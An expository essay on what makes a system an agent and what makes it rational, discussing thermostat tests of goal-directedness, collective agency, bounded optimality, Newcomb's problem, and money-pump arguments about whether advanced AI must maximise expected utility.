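Nothing inside the thermostat has changed. It has never searched, so it was never an optimiser on the internal-search definition. Kenton and colleagues, who use this example themselves, do not count it as an agent under the causal test, because its policy stays the same when its actions have a new effect. The thermostat no longer steers the hall towards 20 degrees. Small departures from that temperature now grow, so the hall is no longer an optimising system with that target on Flint's definition.

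The intentional stance is less decisive. If we say that the thermostat wants the hall at 20 degrees and will succeed, our prediction fails. We could predict the switch correctly by keeping the goal and adding a false belief that the appliance is a heater. But a person would give up that belief after an hour in the cold, whereas the thermostat's behaviour never changes. The plain rule predicts that behaviour just as well without any beliefs or goals.

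The numerical measure gives the oddest result. Suppose utility falls with every degree that the hall's temperature is from 20. With the heater, the thermostat always chose the better of its two settings, which earns the maximum score of 0.69 for each decision. With the cooler, it always chooses the worse one, but it still scores 0.69 because a model policy that always picks the worst option predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the worst possible policy can score as high as the best, and say that this suits a measure of how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. Under that version, replacing the heater with the cooler lowers the same thermostat's score from 0.69 to −0.69.

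Suppose the designer learns about the cooler and reverses the rule, so that the appliance runs only above 20 degrees. The appliance still cannot warm the hall in January, but it no longer makes the hall colder, and in July it will hold the hall at 20. The policy has changed because its effects changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat many AI systems similarly. A program that learned by trial and error and has since stopped learning will not usually adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, but training under the new effects would have produced a different program.

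The redesigned thermostat chooses the better setting again, so its score returns to 0.69 with either version of the measure. We can now also reasonably predict that the hall will tend to be comfortable whatever appliance is installed, provided we attribute the goal to the designer and the thermostat together. The internal-search definition still excludes the thermostat, though the designer may well have compared several ways of wiring it.

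The secrecy matters because the causal test concerns changes that a system can find out about. A person would also fail to adapt if nobody told her about the cooler and she could not feel the cold. The thermostat receives the evidence, since its thermometer reading falls whenever the appliance runs, but it cannot use that evidence to revise its rule. A thermostat would pass the test without a designer if it occasionally reversed its rule for ten minutes and kept whichever version brought the hall closer to 20 degrees.

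### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument concerns how to specify a goal. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, and it might want cheese now or also go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. For any goal that seems to fit, a more detailed one also fits, and they doubt there is a general way to choose between them.

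Rajcic and Søgaard also present cases where seeking a goal looks the same as wandering about. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path the mouse takes is equally good for finding it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score available, so all behaviour counts as equally directed towards the missing cheese. This does not seem a serious problem, because a measure of evidence ought to give zero when nothing the mouse does could reveal whether it wants cheese.

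In a harder case, two mice move at the same time, each trying to reach the cheese first. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The single-agent model behind the measure cannot represent this, and the game-theoretic models that can represent it quickly become too large to solve. This limits the method, but being hard to compute does not make the measure subjective.

Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no distinctive mark. The result is suggestive, but they tried only two kinds of classifier on the raw weights of very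 simple networks, and sorting points into two groups is a weak example of having a goal.

The central argument starts from Dennett's idea that we attribute goals to a system because they help us predict it. If this is right, two different attributions may predict equally well, and neither is the true one. A score then describes how well a model fits the system rather than a property the system has by itself.

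A defender of measurement can accept this and still call the results objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are objective. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the decisions, the outcomes and the utility function will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that researchers did not measure the right variables.

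Experiments can also narrow down what the goal is. With its heater back in place, the original thermostat could be aiming at 20 degrees in the hall or at 20 degrees on its own sensor. If someone puts a warm lamp next to the sensor, the heater stays off while the hall goes cold, which suggests that the goal is the sensor reading. The more detailed questions about cheese can be tested in the same way, though some will always remain untested.

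Rajcic and Søgaard say they are "amenable" to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. Their critique counts against the idea that each system has a single degree of goal-directedness regardless of which variables we use to model it. However, a claim about a particular goal in a particular model may still have a right answer.

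### When a group is one agent

The thermostat and its designer passed the causal test together, which raises the question of when several things count as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose, in the spirit of Dennett, that a group is a collective agent to the extent that treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. They ask partly because several simple AI systems might together form an agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone.

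They start with a detailed causal model that contains every member of the group, and a simpler one in which the group is a single decision-maker. A translation connects the two. It summarises the detailed outcomes and converts each change to the detailed model, y, into a change to the simple one, ω(y). The simple model is a valid abstraction if

P(summarised outcomes of the detailed model after y) = P(outcomes of the simple model after ω(y))

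for every change that the translation covers. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the members and then summarise, or summarise first and intervene on the group. The group counts as an agent if the decision-maker in the simple model responds rationally to some utility function. To exclude empty cases, such as a utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes, its behaviour must also change in at least some circumstances.

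Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common design for learning systems, with an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither is maximising reward, but the pair seems to be. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could describe the pair as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that this description is a valid abstraction and that the combined agent maximises the true reward.

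They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighs the benefits of pollution at home against the harm from the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. They compared the errors with those of a forecast that pollution would not change:

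| How each country votes | Error when countries are agents | Error when forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others (the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two systems, a country behaves much like a single agent. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent is worse than assuming that nothing changes. This may show only that the researchers' neural network could not learn the translation for such an erratic system. The first two results are also partly due to the set-up, because the researchers assumed that a country's utility function has the same form as a citizen's. They present the simulation as a proof of concept.

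Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if every member of a group has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the rest of the world works, the group is not an agent either, except in the empty sense. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps every distinction in what the group observes. For example, describing a building's hundred fixed-rule thermostats as one system does not make them an agent. The proof does not rule out agency if a caretaker rewires the thermostats whenever the appliances change.

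## What makes an agent rational

Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. She will not enjoy it, nobody needs the number, and the job will take days that she could spend better. She also knows she cannot finish unless she keeps track of how many blades she has counted, but she can't be bothered to and doesn't intend to. According to *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021), Talia is irrational in two ways. Her plan is not worth carrying out, and she does not intend to do what she believes it requires.

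If Talia buys a clicker and means to press it once for every blade, her intentions are coherent again, but her plan is still pointless. She might also reason badly, for example by counting the blades in one shady square metre and assuming that grass grows as thickly in the sun. These faults violate different standards of rationality. We might call an agent rational because its attitudes are coherent, because it reasons well, or because it responds correctly to good reasons, including reasons to have some ends and not others.

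### Coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Those beliefs cannot all be true, whatever her cooking is like. Intentions can conflict with beliefs, as Talia's do, and preferences can conflict with one another, as when a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. The axioms of expected utility theory are coherence requirements on preferences.

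An outsider can spot incoherence without knowing much about a person's situation. To judge whether it is sensible for a man to aim for medical school, we would need to know his chances, the cost and whether he would enjoy being a doctor. But if he intends to go, believes that he must take an entrance exam first, and does not intend to take it, we can tell that something is wrong. He could restore coherence by planning to take the exam or by giving up on medicine, but we cannot tell which he should do.

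This makes coherence a weak standard on its own. Fogal and Worsnip describe Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also believes that he himself cannot fly, because he has tried several times and failed. His brother Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim is more coherent than Tom, but he has one more belief that goes against the evidence, and he is more likely to hurt himself by jumping from a high window.

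The philosopher John Broome thinks rationality is only coherence. He accepts that people ought to respond to reasons, but doubts that ordinary speakers mean this when they call someone rational. Fogal and Worsnip noticed that Broome, while making this argument, calls a false belief not irrational because good evidence supports it. They seem to be right about ordinary usage, since people call someone who believes in fairies irrational without first checking whether her beliefs are consistent.

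### Reasoning well

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished what an agent does from how it decides to do it. He called behaviour *substantively* rational when it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces. His example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough nutrients. The prices and nutrient contents of the foods determine the answer, and a shopper who found it by luck would meet the standard as fully as one who calculated it.

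Behaviour is *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A dietician who does the sums properly, but from a misprinted price list, may be procedurally rational and still buy the wrong food. (Philosophers such as Fogal and Worsnip use "substantive rationality" for something else, namely responding correctly to reasons. Simon's version takes the agent's goals as given.)

The distinction matters most when nobody can work out the best answer. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. He cannot compare them all, so telling him to take the shortest doesn't help. He needs a method that finds a good route in a reasonable time. Chess players have the same difficulty, and Simon reports that experts seldom considered as many as 100 branches before making a move. They recognised familiar patterns of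 pieces, looked only at promising lines, and stopped when they found a good enough move, which Simon called satisficing.

A natural way of thinking can also lead people astray. In one kind of experiment, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent Xs and 30 per cent Os. Always guessing X would make them right 70 per cent of the time. Instead, nearly everyone looks for a pattern and ends up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right with a probability of only

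(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists. But looking for patterns is generally a good habit, and someone who does not know that the sequence is random has some excuse for looking for one. Whether we call the guessers irrational depends on whether we are judging the habit or its use in this experiment.

### Judging the program instead of the move

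Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares four standards of rationality and illustrates them with chess. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. It need not know everything, but it would have to work out the consequences of what it knows instantly, which no chess computer can do.

A *calculatively rational* chess program eventually finds the move that was best when it started computing, but it may take 10^50 times too long. A program that searched to the end of the game before every move would run out of time and lose.

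*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the time spent thinking. On each turn, a game-playing program that is rational in this sense finds the best combination of calculations to carry out and move to play. But working out which calculations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than choosing a move.

A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program the same machine can run would do better, on average, in the situations it will face. Such a program always exists, even if nobody knows which one it is, because the machine can hold only a finite number of programs. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions.

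One reason to judge whole programs rather than single decisions is that a good program can still make mistakes. Suppose a program never looks more than six moves ahead, and in one game looking seven moves ahead would have revealed a win. The limit was a mistake in that position, but it can still be justified across all positions, because a program able to recognise such exceptions would have to look for them every time and might lose more from the delay than it gained. Judging single decisions would also reward flukes, since for any position there is a program that plays the best move instantly only because it plays that move whenever it can. Designers also choose a program, which then determines the moves.

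Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for some very simple machines. Their numbers can describe a machine that sorts letters and has three methods of reading an address. The quick method takes 2 seconds and earns an expected reward of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. If it runs only the slow method, it finishes in time for three letters in ten and averages 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If it runs the quick method and then the medium one, it averages

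(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25

and no other sequence does better. But if letters always arrived eight seconds apart, the best program would run the slow method alone and earn 0.7 every time. Bounded optimality thus depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine.

Russell and Subramanian admit that the strict standard is hard to meet with richer programs. They also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match any program on the original machine, however complex the task becomes.

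Neither version requires the program to have beliefs or goals. Russell and Subramanian begin with what an agent does, not with "whether it thinks at all", and the utility function may exist only in the designer's plans. The sorting machine can be bounded-optimal by following a fixed sequence that somebody else worked out. Both versions set a standard for performance, which is closer to strong optimisation than to sound reasoning.

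### Responding to reasons

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and wrongly believes that the petrol in front of him is one. Fogal and Worsnip divide this into two cases. In one, he ordered a gin and tonic and a barman served him the petrol, which looks and smells like the drink. In the other, the petrol looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage.

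In both cases, the facts count against drinking and the man's beliefs count in favour of it. Only his evidence differs, supporting drinking in the bar but not in the garage. Since drinking seems rational in the bar and irrational in the garage, Fogal and Worsnip conclude that this kind of rationality depends on the reasons that the agent's evidence supports.

Some philosophers hope to reduce coherence and responding to reasons to a single standard. Ralph Wedgwood counts a failure to follow the evidence as a kind of incoherence, because he thinks evidence consists of, or at least depends on, other mental states. But someone can honestly overestimate the evidence that her team will win today without having any attitudes that clash. Benjamin Kiesewetter instead explains incoherence in terms of reasons, so that when a person's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must lack good reasons.

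The encyclopedia's counterexample to that proposal is a woman who has good enough reason to go to the supermarket and good enough reason to stay at home, and who would have to cycle to get there. Her reasons separately allow her to intend to go, to believe that she must cycle, and not to intend to cycle, but combining all three is incoherent. Kiesewetter can reply that holding on to an intention she will not carry out may waste her time, which gives her a reason against the combination. On this view, coherence and responding to reasons are still different standards, even if one explains the other.

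They differ most sharply over ends. In a case adapted from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it would be strange to conclude that Jo has a good reason to pick up the cleaver, since abandoning the murder would restore coherence just as well.

Philippa Foot thought that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and that irrational actions are those that defeat the agent's own purposes. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, agrees that a villain can be coherent, but denies it follows that the villain has no reason to behave better. In his view, everyone has moral reasons regardless of what they want, and ignoring them is irrational unless the person could not have known better. This view depends on such reasons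 existing, which he supports without claiming to give a full defence.

There is a similar disagreement about AI design. Stuart Russell objects to machines that optimise fixed objectives, because people find it hard to specify objectives precisely enough to avoid harm. He wants machines to try to find out what people want and to stay uncertain about it. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) reply that people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good. They would not call a machine intelligent if it lacked this ability, however efficiently it satisfied human preferences, though that choice of word does not affect how effective the machine is.

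### The three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in which responding well to the evidence means choosing an option that cannot produce the best outcome. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) discusses this case and a similar one that Donald Regan published in 1980. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the condition but not completely cure it. (Jackson wrote "very likely", but treating the relief as certain simplifies the calculations.) One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

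Give relief a utility of 8, a cure 10 and death −100. Drug A has an expected utility of 8. B and C each have

(1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × −100) = −45

Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. B and C each have an even chance of being the best, but a doctor who always chose the drug most likely to be best would kill about half of such patients.

The score in bits, measured against a random pick from the three drugs, favours a gamble on B or C, just as it favoured the market gardener's risky variety over careful planting.

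Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insisted that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason replies partly that people use "ought" in several senses. If Jill later learns that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that B would have been the right drug to prescribe, and the patient can say that she was right to play safe. Mason thinks that moral rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances. Whoever is correct about morality, Feldman's view doesn't help Jill choose, because she cannot find out which drug would be best.

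### Newcomb's problem

Jill's choice would at least serve her patients well on average. Newcomb's problem divides people over whether rationality can require a choice that predictably leaves the chooser worse off. The physicist William Newcomb came up with the problem in 1960, according to Benford (2010), who worked with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already set the contents of the opaque box. It put in the million if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this, but not which prediction it made.

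As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, Nozick found two ways of reasoning that both seemed valid. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whatever the player chooses. Then the expected winnings are:

- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the box contains. By this reasoning, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

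Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. The predictor has already acted, so the opaque box is either full or empty. Taking both boxes gains the player $1,000 in either case: $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is. Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

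Yudkowsky defends one-boxing in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, under the slogan "Rational agents should WIN". He argues that the predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasoning, and so rejects the complaint that it simply rewards irrational people. He also thinks that a rational person should never envy someone else merely for their choice, because she could have made the same one.

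The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had already written a reply for a two-boxer called Rachel. Her friend Irene takes one box and gets rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who takes one box. But she is not that kind of person, and the predictor knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She envies Irene for having had a million within reach.

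*On Functional Decision Theory* defends the two-boxers with a version in which both boxes are transparent. A one-boxer who sees the million would have to leave behind $1,000 that she can also see. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, recommends leaving it. A player following the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended each choice. If it recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably not have put the million in the box.

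The theory also tells a man to refuse to pay a blackmailer one dollar even if refusing will ruin him, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. *On Functional Decision Theory* replies that he is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. Followers of the theory don't always win either, since they would do badly in a world where someone set out to punish them for following it. An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail could instead give it a strong sense of pride without changing its decision theory.

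Both sides agree that a player who could commit herself before the prediction should commit to taking one box. The engineer would also build a one-boxer if he expected the agent to face this predictor often. They disagree about whether a choice is rational because it comes from the disposition that pays best. Yudkowsky's slogan is good advice for designing an agent, but it doesn't refute Rachel, who was choosing an action after the chance to choose a disposition had passed. She still has to accept that people who reason as she does will predictably go home with less money. Coherence can't settle the matter, because both women can have consistent attitudes, and may have thought carefully, while disagreeing about what counts as a reason.

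### When nothing helps

In some situations, no way of choosing between the options works. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) describes a player who may take one of two opaque boxes, but not both. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expects her not to take. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, she has a 40 per cent chance of getting the money whichever box she takes. As soon as she chooses one, she has reason to think that she should have chosen the other. She would have an even chance if she tossed a coin that the predictor could not foresee. But if the predictor can also foresee the coin toss and never makes a mistake, she will always open an empty box.

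*Unsuccessful agents* lists an adversary of this kind as one reason an agent may be unable to achieve what it values. An agent may also be unable to observe the things it cares about, or its possible models of the world may all be too crude. Or it may have no input or output at all, like a program that plans delivery routes on a computer disconnected from everything else. Every morning the program works out an excellent route from the last traffic data it received, but this has no effect on where the vans go.

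Researchers who define agents by their behaviour may find the idea of a completely unsuccessful agent contradictory. *Unsuccessful agents* treats agency as a matter of internal structure, so the route planner is still an agent. Its optimisation power over the deliveries is zero, however well it reasons. It is bounded-optimal by Russell and Subramanian's standard, but so is every other program on that computer, including one that only prints zeros, because none of them affects the deliveries. Simon's procedural standard still distinguishes the planner from the program that prints zeros.

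## Whether rational agents must maximise expected utility

The usual argument that advanced AI will become coherent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent does not act as if it were maximising expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off by its own lights.
2. Advanced AI systems will not fall for such trades.
3. Therefore, advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

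An agent with circular preferences can lose money even when nobody is cheating it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities. Such a strategy is *dominated*, which means that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

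### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result.) Two of its four axioms are already familiar: the agent's ranking of lotteries must be complete, with no gaps, and transitive. The other two are:

- **Independence:** if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise some third lottery Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z.
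- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o), summed over all outcomes o

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X.

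Independence is easy to violate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. But the second pair of lotteries is the first pair preceded by a draw that leaves her with nothing one time in three.

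No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference requires

u($1m) > 1/2 × u($3m)

and her second requires 1/3 × u($3m) > 2/3 × u($1m), which is the same as

1/2 × u($3m) > u($1m)

Continuity rules out a different sort of caution. Someone violates it if she prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept even the tiniest risk of death to get the second bar.

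The theorem guarantees that an observer can describe the agent's choices with a utility function, but not that the agent calculates with one. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction by Yudkowsky, illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can train nurses in hygiene for $10,000 and save 100 lives, buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three, or pay $1 million for a liver transplant and save one.

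If the administrator saves as many people as his budget allows, his choices will fit some fixed price per life, apart from complications over options too big for the budget. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. An observer can say that he values a life at $510,000, or equally well at $590,000. He may have neither figure in mind, and may hate the idea of pricing a life.

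### Paying to go round in circles

The theorem contains nothing about trades or losses, so the first premise needs further support. That support usually comes from money pumps, in which an agent loses money through a series of trades and ends up with only what it could have had for free.

The traveller in the earlier example prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She has a ticket to Cardiff. A travel agent offers to change it to Amsterdam for a penny, and she accepts. For another penny he changes Amsterdam to Bangkok, and for a third he changes Bangkok to Cardiff. She now has the ticket she started with and is three pence poorer.

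She can escape if she knows the offers in advance. She can predict that she would accept the last change, so accepting the second would take her back to Cardiff. She prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, so she stops after one change, having paid a penny for a ticket she likes better.

Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. The travel agent first offers to leave her alone, with her Cardiff ticket, for a penny. If she refuses, he will offer her Bangkok for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer her Amsterdam for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take Amsterdam over Cardiff. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and she would take Bangkok. So her choice now is between Bangkok and Cardiff minus a penny. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by more than a penny, so she pays, even though refusing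 all three offers would have left her with the same ticket for free.

She could resolve in advance to refuse every offer. But when the travel agent offered her Amsterdam, she would have to turn down a ticket she prefers to the one she has. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice.

A similar scheme works against the woman who violated independence. She has a lottery ticket with a two-in-three chance of surviving a first draw, after which it gives her an even chance of $3 million. A dealer tells her that if the ticket survives, he will offer to replace the even chance with $1 million for certain. She knows that she would accept, so keeping the ticket would give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the original one-in-three chance of $3 million, so she pays the dealer a dollar not to make the offer. She could have kept the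 same chance for free by refusing his offer.

Continuity is different, because nobody has found a true money pump for it. Someone who refuses all risk of death for the sake of a chocolate bar will pay some fixed sum, perhaps a penny, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of death, and will still pay it when the chance is one in a trillion. Gustafsson thinks this is close enough to exploitation to count as irrational. But the penny buys a lower risk of death, so it is not a sure loss. An AI that thought the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would behave the same way. It would not be easy to exploit, because a swindler who demanded £100 to prevent such suffering would have to convince it that there was no better way to spend the money.

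The first premise is therefore too strong. Its defenders could either keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or drop it and use a more general theory, which would predict less about how agents behave.

### Trading across a gap

Completeness is a more serious problem for the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the egg's owner prefers neither, and that adding or subtracting a dollar does not create a preference.

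A dealer offers her the album in exchange for the egg. She does not prefer the egg to the album, so she may well accept. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She does not prefer keeping the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so she may well accept again. She now has her egg back and is a dollar poorer.

Unlike the traveller, she could have refused at either step without going against her preferences. Thornley proposes that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album, so she will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album, which she does not consider worse than the egg.

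Thornley argues that the policy could never force her to act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming, reasons backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turns down the egg to choose later between two other things, and the policy rules out one of them because it is worse than the egg. The policy would force her to act against a preference only if she liked the remaining option even less. But then both options would be worse than the egg, and with foresight she would never have turned the egg down.

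### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley claims more broadly that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, and related theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey do much the same. Dominated strategies don't appear in any of these theorems. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they place no limits on that person's preferences.

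The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that rational agents must maximise expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify an action for everything the agent might observe. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every set of circumstances a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

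Yudkowsky replied in the comments that these assumptions are easy to supply. If someone's preferences are circular, he will charge her a penny for each swap. If she cannot compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps his money pump, and she shouldn't object because she has no preference. Adding these two steps to the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem, so in his view Thornley's claim is false.

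Thornley answered that his policy lets the owner of the egg object. He added that charging for swaps rules out only cyclic preferences. Someone might prefer the egg to a painting and the painting to a vase, but have a gap between the egg and the vase. Her preferences would then be neither transitive nor cyclic.

A commenter tried to construct a money pump for this agent too. She is offered the egg or the vase. If she takes the vase, she can exchange it for the painting for a penny, and then exchange the painting for the egg for another penny. Thornley replied that with foresight she would take the egg at once. The commenter pointed out that she would even pay a penny to do so, although she might have taken the vase if there had been no later offers. She would be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with something worse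 than an alternative she could have had.

He also became less sure that it is reasonable to assume knowledge of future trades when predicting what advanced AI will do. This concession is important because only if she has that knowledge is his policy guaranteed not to conflict with her preferences. Without it, a loss may show only that she was badly informed.

Another critic offered a theorem. It assigns to every pair of worlds the amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other, and it supposes that the agent never pays anything overall for a series of moves that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would not return from the third to the first, even for free. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted this as a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness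 by assigning an amount to every pair.

Some of the dispute is about words. One commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* compared its title to a claim that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem also has assumptions, and it is still a theorem when people question them. But Thornley is right that none of the coherence theorems shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences must suffer avoidable losses, which is the step that matters here.

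Yudkowsky also wanted an example of a powerful system that steers the future, has incomplete preferences and is not dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well cite a rock, which has no preferences and so falls outside the theorem. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a single gap in its preferences. Another commenter thought such an agent would be almost the same as a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid being dominated, and that one with many gaps might behave quite differently from a maximiser.

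### A pump that works without luck

Gustafsson accepts that the simple scheme with the egg and the album is unreliable, because the dealer may end up with the egg while the owner happily keeps the album. He also thinks the owner would be irrational to make the first trade, since it cannot lead to anything she prefers to the egg and might lead to something worse. So he assumes she takes precautions, and he designs a pump that exploits them.

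The dealer will make up to four offers, ending as soon as she accepts one. She may:

1. keep the egg and pay him $1 to go away
2. keep the egg and pay him $2 to go away
3. swap the egg for the album
4. swap the egg for the album and pay him $1

She could accept or refuse the fourth offer. At the third, she can have the album for free, while refusing might leave her with the album minus a dollar and cannot lead to anything she prefers, so she would take the album as a precaution. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and could choose either. At the first, she can have the egg minus $1. Refusing might leave her with the egg minus $2 and cannot lead to anything she prefers, so she pays the dollar. If she had refused all four offers, she would still have had the egg and the dollar.

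Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. If she refuses the album at the third offer, the policy stops her from accepting the album minus a dollar at the fourth. If she refuses to pay $1, it stops her from paying $2. She can therefore safely turn down the first offer.

Gustafsson replies that breaking the policy would not be irrational. At the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album for free. Her only reason for rejecting the album minus a dollar was that she could have had the album for free, and that opportunity is now a sunk cost. Her choice should depend only on the two options she still has, and she has no preference between them.

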